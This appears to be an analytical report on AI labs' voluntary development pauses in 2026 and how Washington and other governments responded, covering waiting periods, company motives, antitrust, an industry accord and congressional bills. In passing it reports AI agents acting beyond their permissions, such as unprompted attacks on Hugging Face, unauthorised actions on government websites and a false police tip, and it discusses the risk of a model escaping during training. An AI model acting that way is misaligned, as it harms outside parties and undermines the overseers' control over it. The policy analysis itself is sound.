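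Anthropic also took several steps on its own, which Amodei described as experiments. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

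| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Other training | Two weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |
| Anthropic, training | Pre-training of its next model | Existing products, safety and security work | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security |
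| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | Sales of models already released | No fixed end | Better filters against misuse |

Where a condition is known, the company itself judges whether the condition has been met. Embedded evaluators could make these judgements easier to trust. Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting someone other than the company refuse permission.

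OpenAI's memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

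OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of about 20, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model can learn to use tools or carry out cyberattacks in later training without getting any better at predicting text. A threshold based only on perplexity could therefore miss some dangerous improvements, as thresholds based on computing power can.

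The memo also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei's outline is much closer to something a legislature could pass.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei called the delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He said the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks could therefore be a large part of a company's lead.

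The proposed waits would do much less to delay superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

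The total is so small because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose that model makes them four times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them five times as fast. In 60 days with the old model they do work that would take 48 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 12 days. If the new model would make them ten times as fast, the same wait delays them by 36 days. A waiting period therefore slows researchers more when the new model is much better than the last one, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

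The 126-day figure also leaves out the rest of his plan, under which evaluators could use the 60 days to test the new model and the government could extend the delay if they found something alarming. The wait would then serve more as an inspection period than as a way to slow development. Anthropic's own 14-day period gives outsiders much less time and no power to extend it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. He wants development to stop. Even if superintelligence is six generations of models away, as he assumes, six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. The objection is strong against anyone who thinks disaster is likely at any speed. Amodei thinks that careful developers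 can make the risk very small, so a little extra time is worth much more to him.

### Why companies might ask for limits on themselves

Most companies oppose limits on their own business, but AI companies have asked for them. This has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the companies should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Accept losses to reduce the danger even when nobody forces them to |
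| A collective-action problem | Take small steps alone and ask for larger ones that also bind their rivals |
| Regulatory capture | Ask for rules that burden weaker competitors more than themselves |
| Protection from lawsuits, staff or investors | Speak up when they are in trouble, and promise little |

Some of the steps involved sacrifices large enough to suggest real fear. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers. Employees' views are perhaps better evidence than executives' statements, since employees do not speak for the company and many would presumably profit from faster growth. VandeHei and Allen report that many at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are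 no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

OpenAI may have given up less than it appeared to. By early September it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui. A company in that position may be able to use idle training chips to serve customers. Fear alone also cannot explain why Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days and then adopted a 14-day wait.

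That gap is consistent with a collective-action problem. If a rival is two or three months behind, a company that waits 60 days alone could lose most of its lead, but it would lose much less by waiting 14. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

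Amodei has long had another answer to this problem, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts job candidates who care about that practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may work for practices such as embedded evaluators, which cost little and impress recruits. It is less likely to work for a long wait, because a rival gains more by ignoring the wait than by copying it.

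The collective-action explanation accounts for Amodei's reluctance to wait 60 days alone, but not for his opposition to a general pause, which would bind his rivals as well. He opposes a general pause because he disagrees with the pause campaigners about the benefits of AI and about China. The explanation also fits OpenAI poorly, because a company that mainly wanted to bind its rivals would be expected to propose a definite limit and someone to enforce it, and OpenAI did not.

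Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% at one with $100 million. Anthropic had already accepted embedded evaluators, so requiring them would raise its costs less than those of a rival that had none.

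But the plan would exempt most of the small developers Sacks has in mind, because it applies only at or near the frontier. The speed limit would also restrict the leader most. Under Anthropic's version, a company has to wait only after training a model that advances the frontier, so a competitor that merely catches up would not have to wait. A leader trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose such a rule. Regulatory capture could still happen later, while officials decide which companies count as "near the frontier" and who gets a licence to test models. The exemption also has the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047, which is that it leaves out smaller models that might be dangerous.

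In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. This is a good reason to have an outside regulator, but a weaker objection to the November proposal, in which Amodei asks for one.

The timing of the announcements fits self-protection better than the other three explanations. OpenAI's August pause followed the news about Hugging Face, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports it alongside a threat of Senate action by Bernie Sanders. Altman spoke to staff about a joint pause after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Amodei's November essay appeared six days after Axios reported the employees' fears about unreleased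 models. But incidents can also frighten people, so the timing is compatible with sincere concern too.

It is harder to judge whether the stock listing was a motive. Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares days before a call in June for AI companies to be able to pause, and Scientific American reports that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. A dramatic warning advertises how powerful a product is, and a company that has told investors about a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. But most companies about to sell shares avoid suggesting that their product could escape human control. The shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Anthropic announced its delays, so the announcement could not have raised the offering price.

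Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. If that was a reaction to the delay, shareholders probably thought it would cost Anthropic little or would prevent something worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contrasts the rise with mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, who were once the company's closest allies.

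Most of what the companies asked for is explained by a collective-action problem, in which people are at least partly afraid of AI but no company wants to slow down alone. Pressure from staff and politicians helps explain the timing. Regulatory capture explains the least so far, but it would become more plausible if the companies supported a law in principle and then opposed every version that put an independent agency in charge.

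### May rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their argument that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

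The subscribers' theory has some legal basis. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly hold back a better product leave customers with a worse one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous, and that only Congress can make that exception.

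The subscribers will find it harder to prove that an agreement exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show a conspiracy. A company may pause for its own reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they did so, at different times and with different conditions. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Public endorsements of an essay therefore look like weak evidence of an agreement. Altman's remarks to staff about coordinating a pause with rivals look like stronger evidence, though considering an agreement does not prove that the companies made one.

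The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Sharing warnings about a dangerous flaw is usually safe, and in 2014 US antitrust officials issued a statement reassuring companies that share information about cyberattacks. A promise among rivals not to train or release a model before a certain date is much riskier. Amodei had this kind of coordination in mind when he called some useful steps "legally challenging". He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, since without a waiver a company can improve its own safeguards but cannot safely agree with rivals on how fast to develop AI.

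A waiver has its own risks, because companies could use it to delay a cheaper product or keep prices high in the name of safety. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make a government lawsuit less likely, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did.

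A compulsory waiting period would avoid most of this antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. If officials wanted a shared pause without requiring one, they could try the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report large training runs. The act gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision.

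## How governments answered the calls for a slowdown, September to December 2026

Two days after Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development in September 2026, President Trump called the danger a hoax. His tone softened over the autumn, but by early December the federal government had not required any company to slow down. It had a voluntary accord, a task force, a consumer protection investigation and many bills. Other governments mostly proposed agreements that had few signatories or no penalties.

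### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump first responded on 13 September in Ireland, where he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). The next day he wrote on his social network that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He found it odd that industry leaders were asking for rules that could bankrupt them. He added that President Xi had just promised not to hinder AI in China, and that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet had. He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

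These arguments about motives, rivals and growth do not bear on whether companies can control their models, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company without being asked to.

By November Trump was more accommodating. When a television interviewer asked whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said that the dangers were manageable, that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, and that he didn't mind guardrails as long as the country did not end up a distant second (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Ten days later, on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026)).

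Trump's position changed less than the quotations suggest. In September he had already said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would deal with AI's risks if necessary, according to *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. He could also welcome guardrails that companies build for themselves and still oppose robust regulation. In November he did concede that there was a danger to manage. That at least made it possible to bargain with him over a bill, since a president who thinks a danger is invented has no reason to sign one. He did not name a bill he would sign.

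### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump's main response was an agreement he signed with six company leaders. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI, alongside the heads of Google and Meta, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

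1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It watches for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company verifies that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
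3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

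There is no penalty for breaking the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected companies to behave because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". None of the four steps requires a company to stop training a model or keep it off the market, whatever the auditor finds. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own threshold.

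The outside audit and the board committee go beyond the White House pledges of 2023, which concentrated on testing and security. But NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead, arguing that companies racing each other leave the public to bear the consequences of their decisions.

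The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Two events soon showed the limits of self-policing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal checking team does little if executives can ignore it, though under the accord it would also report to independent directors. Then, on 8 October, Anthropic told officials that its models had taken unauthorised actions on government websites, which Amodei had not mentioned at the White House. Nothing in the four layers required Anthropic to tell the government sooner. *Washington's message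 to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official's complaint that "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

### A task force and an old consumer law

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The name follows Trump's order, signed on the day of the accord, that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)). Official American usage therefore applies the new term to all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

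The task force has been developing a process for companies to report incidents. Curi found that the companies wanted clearer instructions and did not find the process straightforward. This reporting could give officials much of the information that a law would, as long as companies cooperate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, went further, using powers it already had. It opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding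 AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs models.

Since 1938 the FTC has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. This power could give voluntary promises some legal force. If a company falsely told customers that independent auditors checked its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. Nobody has tested this with the September accord.

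To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. This standard is measured because it requires evidence and weighs harms against benefits. But it is poorly suited to the danger that worried Amodei most, a model escaping during training. Such a model has no customers yet, so a law about the treatment of customers may not cover it.

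### The bills in Congress

Congress had no shortage of proposals, and some of them had sponsors from both parties.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until federal safeguards exist, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September; sponsors still pressing for it on 1 December |
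| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz | Create a safety board with power to set binding standards, and give it early access to new models | Ted Cruz objected on 29 September |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote in September |
| John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
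| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require a "kill switch" that a person can use to shut a system down | Lieu promoted it again in September |

The most restrictive proposal is the Sanders-Casar bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban and a new Cabinet-level department that would police the industry. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar wants to forbid AI that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes as "too powerful for humans to control". That description is much narrower than a label that federal agencies now apply to all AI, so a statute would have to define the term very carefully.

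Warner's bill was much milder. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) gives its full name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and let a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department examine each model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

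On 29 September, while Trump had lunch with the technology executives, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

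Cruz's objection to Warner's bill only closed a shortcut, which was very unlikely to work for a contested bill with no number yet. Senate leaders could still have scheduled a normal vote, in which most bills need 60 of the 100 senators, and Trump could have vetoed the result. Cruz's own talks were also in trouble. He and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there would be no committee action before the election. A day after stopping Warner, Cruz blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). Deepfakes already have many known victims, so uncertainty about future harm cannot explain all the objections.

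ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that a bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but the recommendation had little result. A bill on children's safety online had also stalled repeatedly. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Warner. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

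In October, Anthropic drafted its own bill, which proposed federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy the company had broadly opposed. The bill defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, Anthropic's head of public affairs withdrew parts of the draft.

State laws contain numbers like this one, callous as it sounds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A law is precautionary if it requires developers to assess in advance whether a model could kill 50 people, but not if its duties begin only after 50 people have died. Critics of a threshold based on deaths have a strong case against the second kind of law but a weaker one against the first, since any law about catastrophes has to define them.

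### Why the warnings annoyed both parties

Washington insiders in both parties told Curi that they wished the heads of AI companies would say less and build their products safely. Republicans complained mainly that the executives were alarming the public. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Senator John Curtis thought the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public. The complaints from Democrats were mainly about whether the industry could be trusted. Representative Ro Khanna said billionaires could not be relied on to keep people safe, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to attack the industry's political spending and its closeness to Trump.

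Officials also disliked how the companies communicated. The companies tended to publish bad news on Friday evenings and important essays at weekends, and officials in Washington could not tell whether this was a tactic or inexperience. Executives sometimes promised prosperity and warned of doom in the same appearance. OpenAI's proposals also caused suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called them vague and thought the company really wanted to stop states from regulating.

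These complaints explain the bad temper better than they explain the lack of a law. People who distrust a company have more reason to want an independent inspector, and many Democrats drew that conclusion. For Republicans who already preferred to leave the industry alone, the executives' mixed messages were a convenient reason to discount the warnings. Sacks said that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated this. That advice doesn't address the collective-action problem the companies had described.

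### Paris, the United Nations and Beijing

Other governments were more willing to say that AI needed common rules. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

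At the White House six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had agreed to outside auditors, so the promise of testing is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. They may have wanted to avoid a foreign government's initiative that their own government had not joined, but that is a guess. Without the United States and China, the six countries can share warnings but can do little to slow frontier development, which happens mostly elsewhere.

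On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The British prime minister called for an international pact to keep AI under human control. Both proposals are more ambitious than the Paris Call, and both depend on governments that had just declined to sign something milder. The UN has no power to inspect a data centre in California or Shanghai without the host country's consent.

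During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could matter a great deal if an AI system that nobody controls attacks a network and the victim suspects the other government. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down wider cooperation. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters.

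| Response | Who takes part | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | No penalty |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No common limits to enforce |
| US-China channel | Two governments | It restricts nobody |
| FTC investigation | US companies that serve consumers | Possible legal action under existing law |

### Which incentives fit

American politicians most often gave rivalry with China as their reason. It is a serious reason to oppose a long pause by one country, but it is less convincing against Warner's bill. The bill's 45 days apply to release, not to training, and a company could let officials examine a model while its own staff finished testing it, so the United States might lose almost none of its lead. A full 45-day loss would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which Amodei had put at no more than 6 to 12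 months.

Trump's reasoning about China also works only if the danger is small. In the two-country game described earlier, a country that expects little damage from racing should race whatever its rival does, while one that fears great damage should seek a deal it can verify. Trump refused further cooperation because America was ahead, but someone who believed Amodei's warnings would see that lead as an advantage in negotiating limits. His low estimate of the danger therefore shaped his choice at least as much as rivalry did.

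Growth and share prices are a plausible motive too. Spending on data centres had sped up the economy, and rising shares had encouraged richer Americans to spend more. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argued that Trump opposed a slowdown because he could not risk the slump that would follow. Burry's claim that the AI boom was the only thing holding up the economy looks overstated. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effect of the stock market. A sudden fall in share prices could still do more damage than those figures imply, so a president would have reason to fear a halt in development. But a duty to report incidents would not threaten the boom, and investors had stayed calm about a much bigger step, as Anthropic's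 shares rose on the day it announced a delay to its next model.

Because of the election, the House left for six weeks in September and the Senate stayed away until after 3 November. It is less clear that the campaign made politicians more cautious. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that development must slow down, and Democrats saw an issue they could win on. If the campaign had been the main obstacle, Congress should have moved quickly once it was over, but a month later there was still no federal law on frontier models. Trump's milder remarks did come within a week of the vote, in which data centres had done badly almost everywhere, but the timing only suggests a link.

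Existing powers best explain the form of the response. The FTC could send subpoenas without anyone else's approval, and the president could quickly convene executives, name a task force and rename a technology. Creating a safety board would require a law, which would need the support of the House, 60 senators and the president. Officials' preferences also affect how they use their powers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance openly preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

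### Did the incidents work as focusing events?

The year's incidents pushed AI up the agenda, as focusing events are expected to. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The incidents also shaped what the companies promised, since the White House accord's clause about models that break into other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

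The Hugging Face attack did not produce a law, and it may not have caused most of the activity in Congress. It became public in July, but Solender dates the burst of bipartisan proposals to the week in September after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out about existential risk. Lawmakers seem to have responded more to frightened insiders than to the attack.

Part of the reason is that few people could picture a victim. In July, for example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The incident is unsettling, but it was much easier to overlook than a reactor accident or an escaped virus would have been, because nobody was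 hurt and the public heard about it from the company months later.

Congress can act fast after a shock, as it did when it agreed on rescue measures during the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. Even Schatz, one of the senators most eager to act on AI, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and could otherwise wait for the session after it. Waiting for a catastrophe before acting urgently can work for harms a country can recover from, but not for the irreversible ones that Amodei and the campaigners fear.

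### Was it prudent not to legislate?

Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and arguably nobody did. The bills ranged from a reporting requirement to a permanent ban backed by prison sentences. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. Some proposals were harder to carry out than they sounded. A kill switch, for instance, works on computers the company controls but might not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. Even Anthropic, which knew more about frontier models than any legislator, withdrew parts of its own bill within weeks. Congress rarely abolishes a new regulator, which was a reason not to create one through a procedure that allows no amendments. Meanwhile, the most worried companies were already pausing some of their work.

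One argument for calling Washington's delay a failure is that the issue was not new. Congress had heard proposals for licensing in 2023 and received its own working group's recommendations in 2024. "Delay is going to prove very costly," said Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a non-partisan group that works to improve government. Waiting is valuable when the time is used to learn, but Washington had arranged to learn mainly what companies chose to tell it. The companies' pauses were also voluntary, and Schatz doubted that firms heading for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

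Each side is right about some of the proposals. The case for restraint is strong against the Sanders-Casar ban, which few lawmakers had studied and which would do great harm if the warnings are wrong. It is also reasonable against a board with wide powers to set standards. It is weak against compulsory incident reports, which impose little burden, make sense under almost any view of the danger, and would help Congress write any later law. Under Warner's 30-day limit, officials might have learned of Anthropic's incidents before the White House meeting, depending on when the 30 days began. Cruz objected to how much power the bill gave the board and to what it left out about state laws. Congress could have passed the reporting requirement on its own without settling either question.
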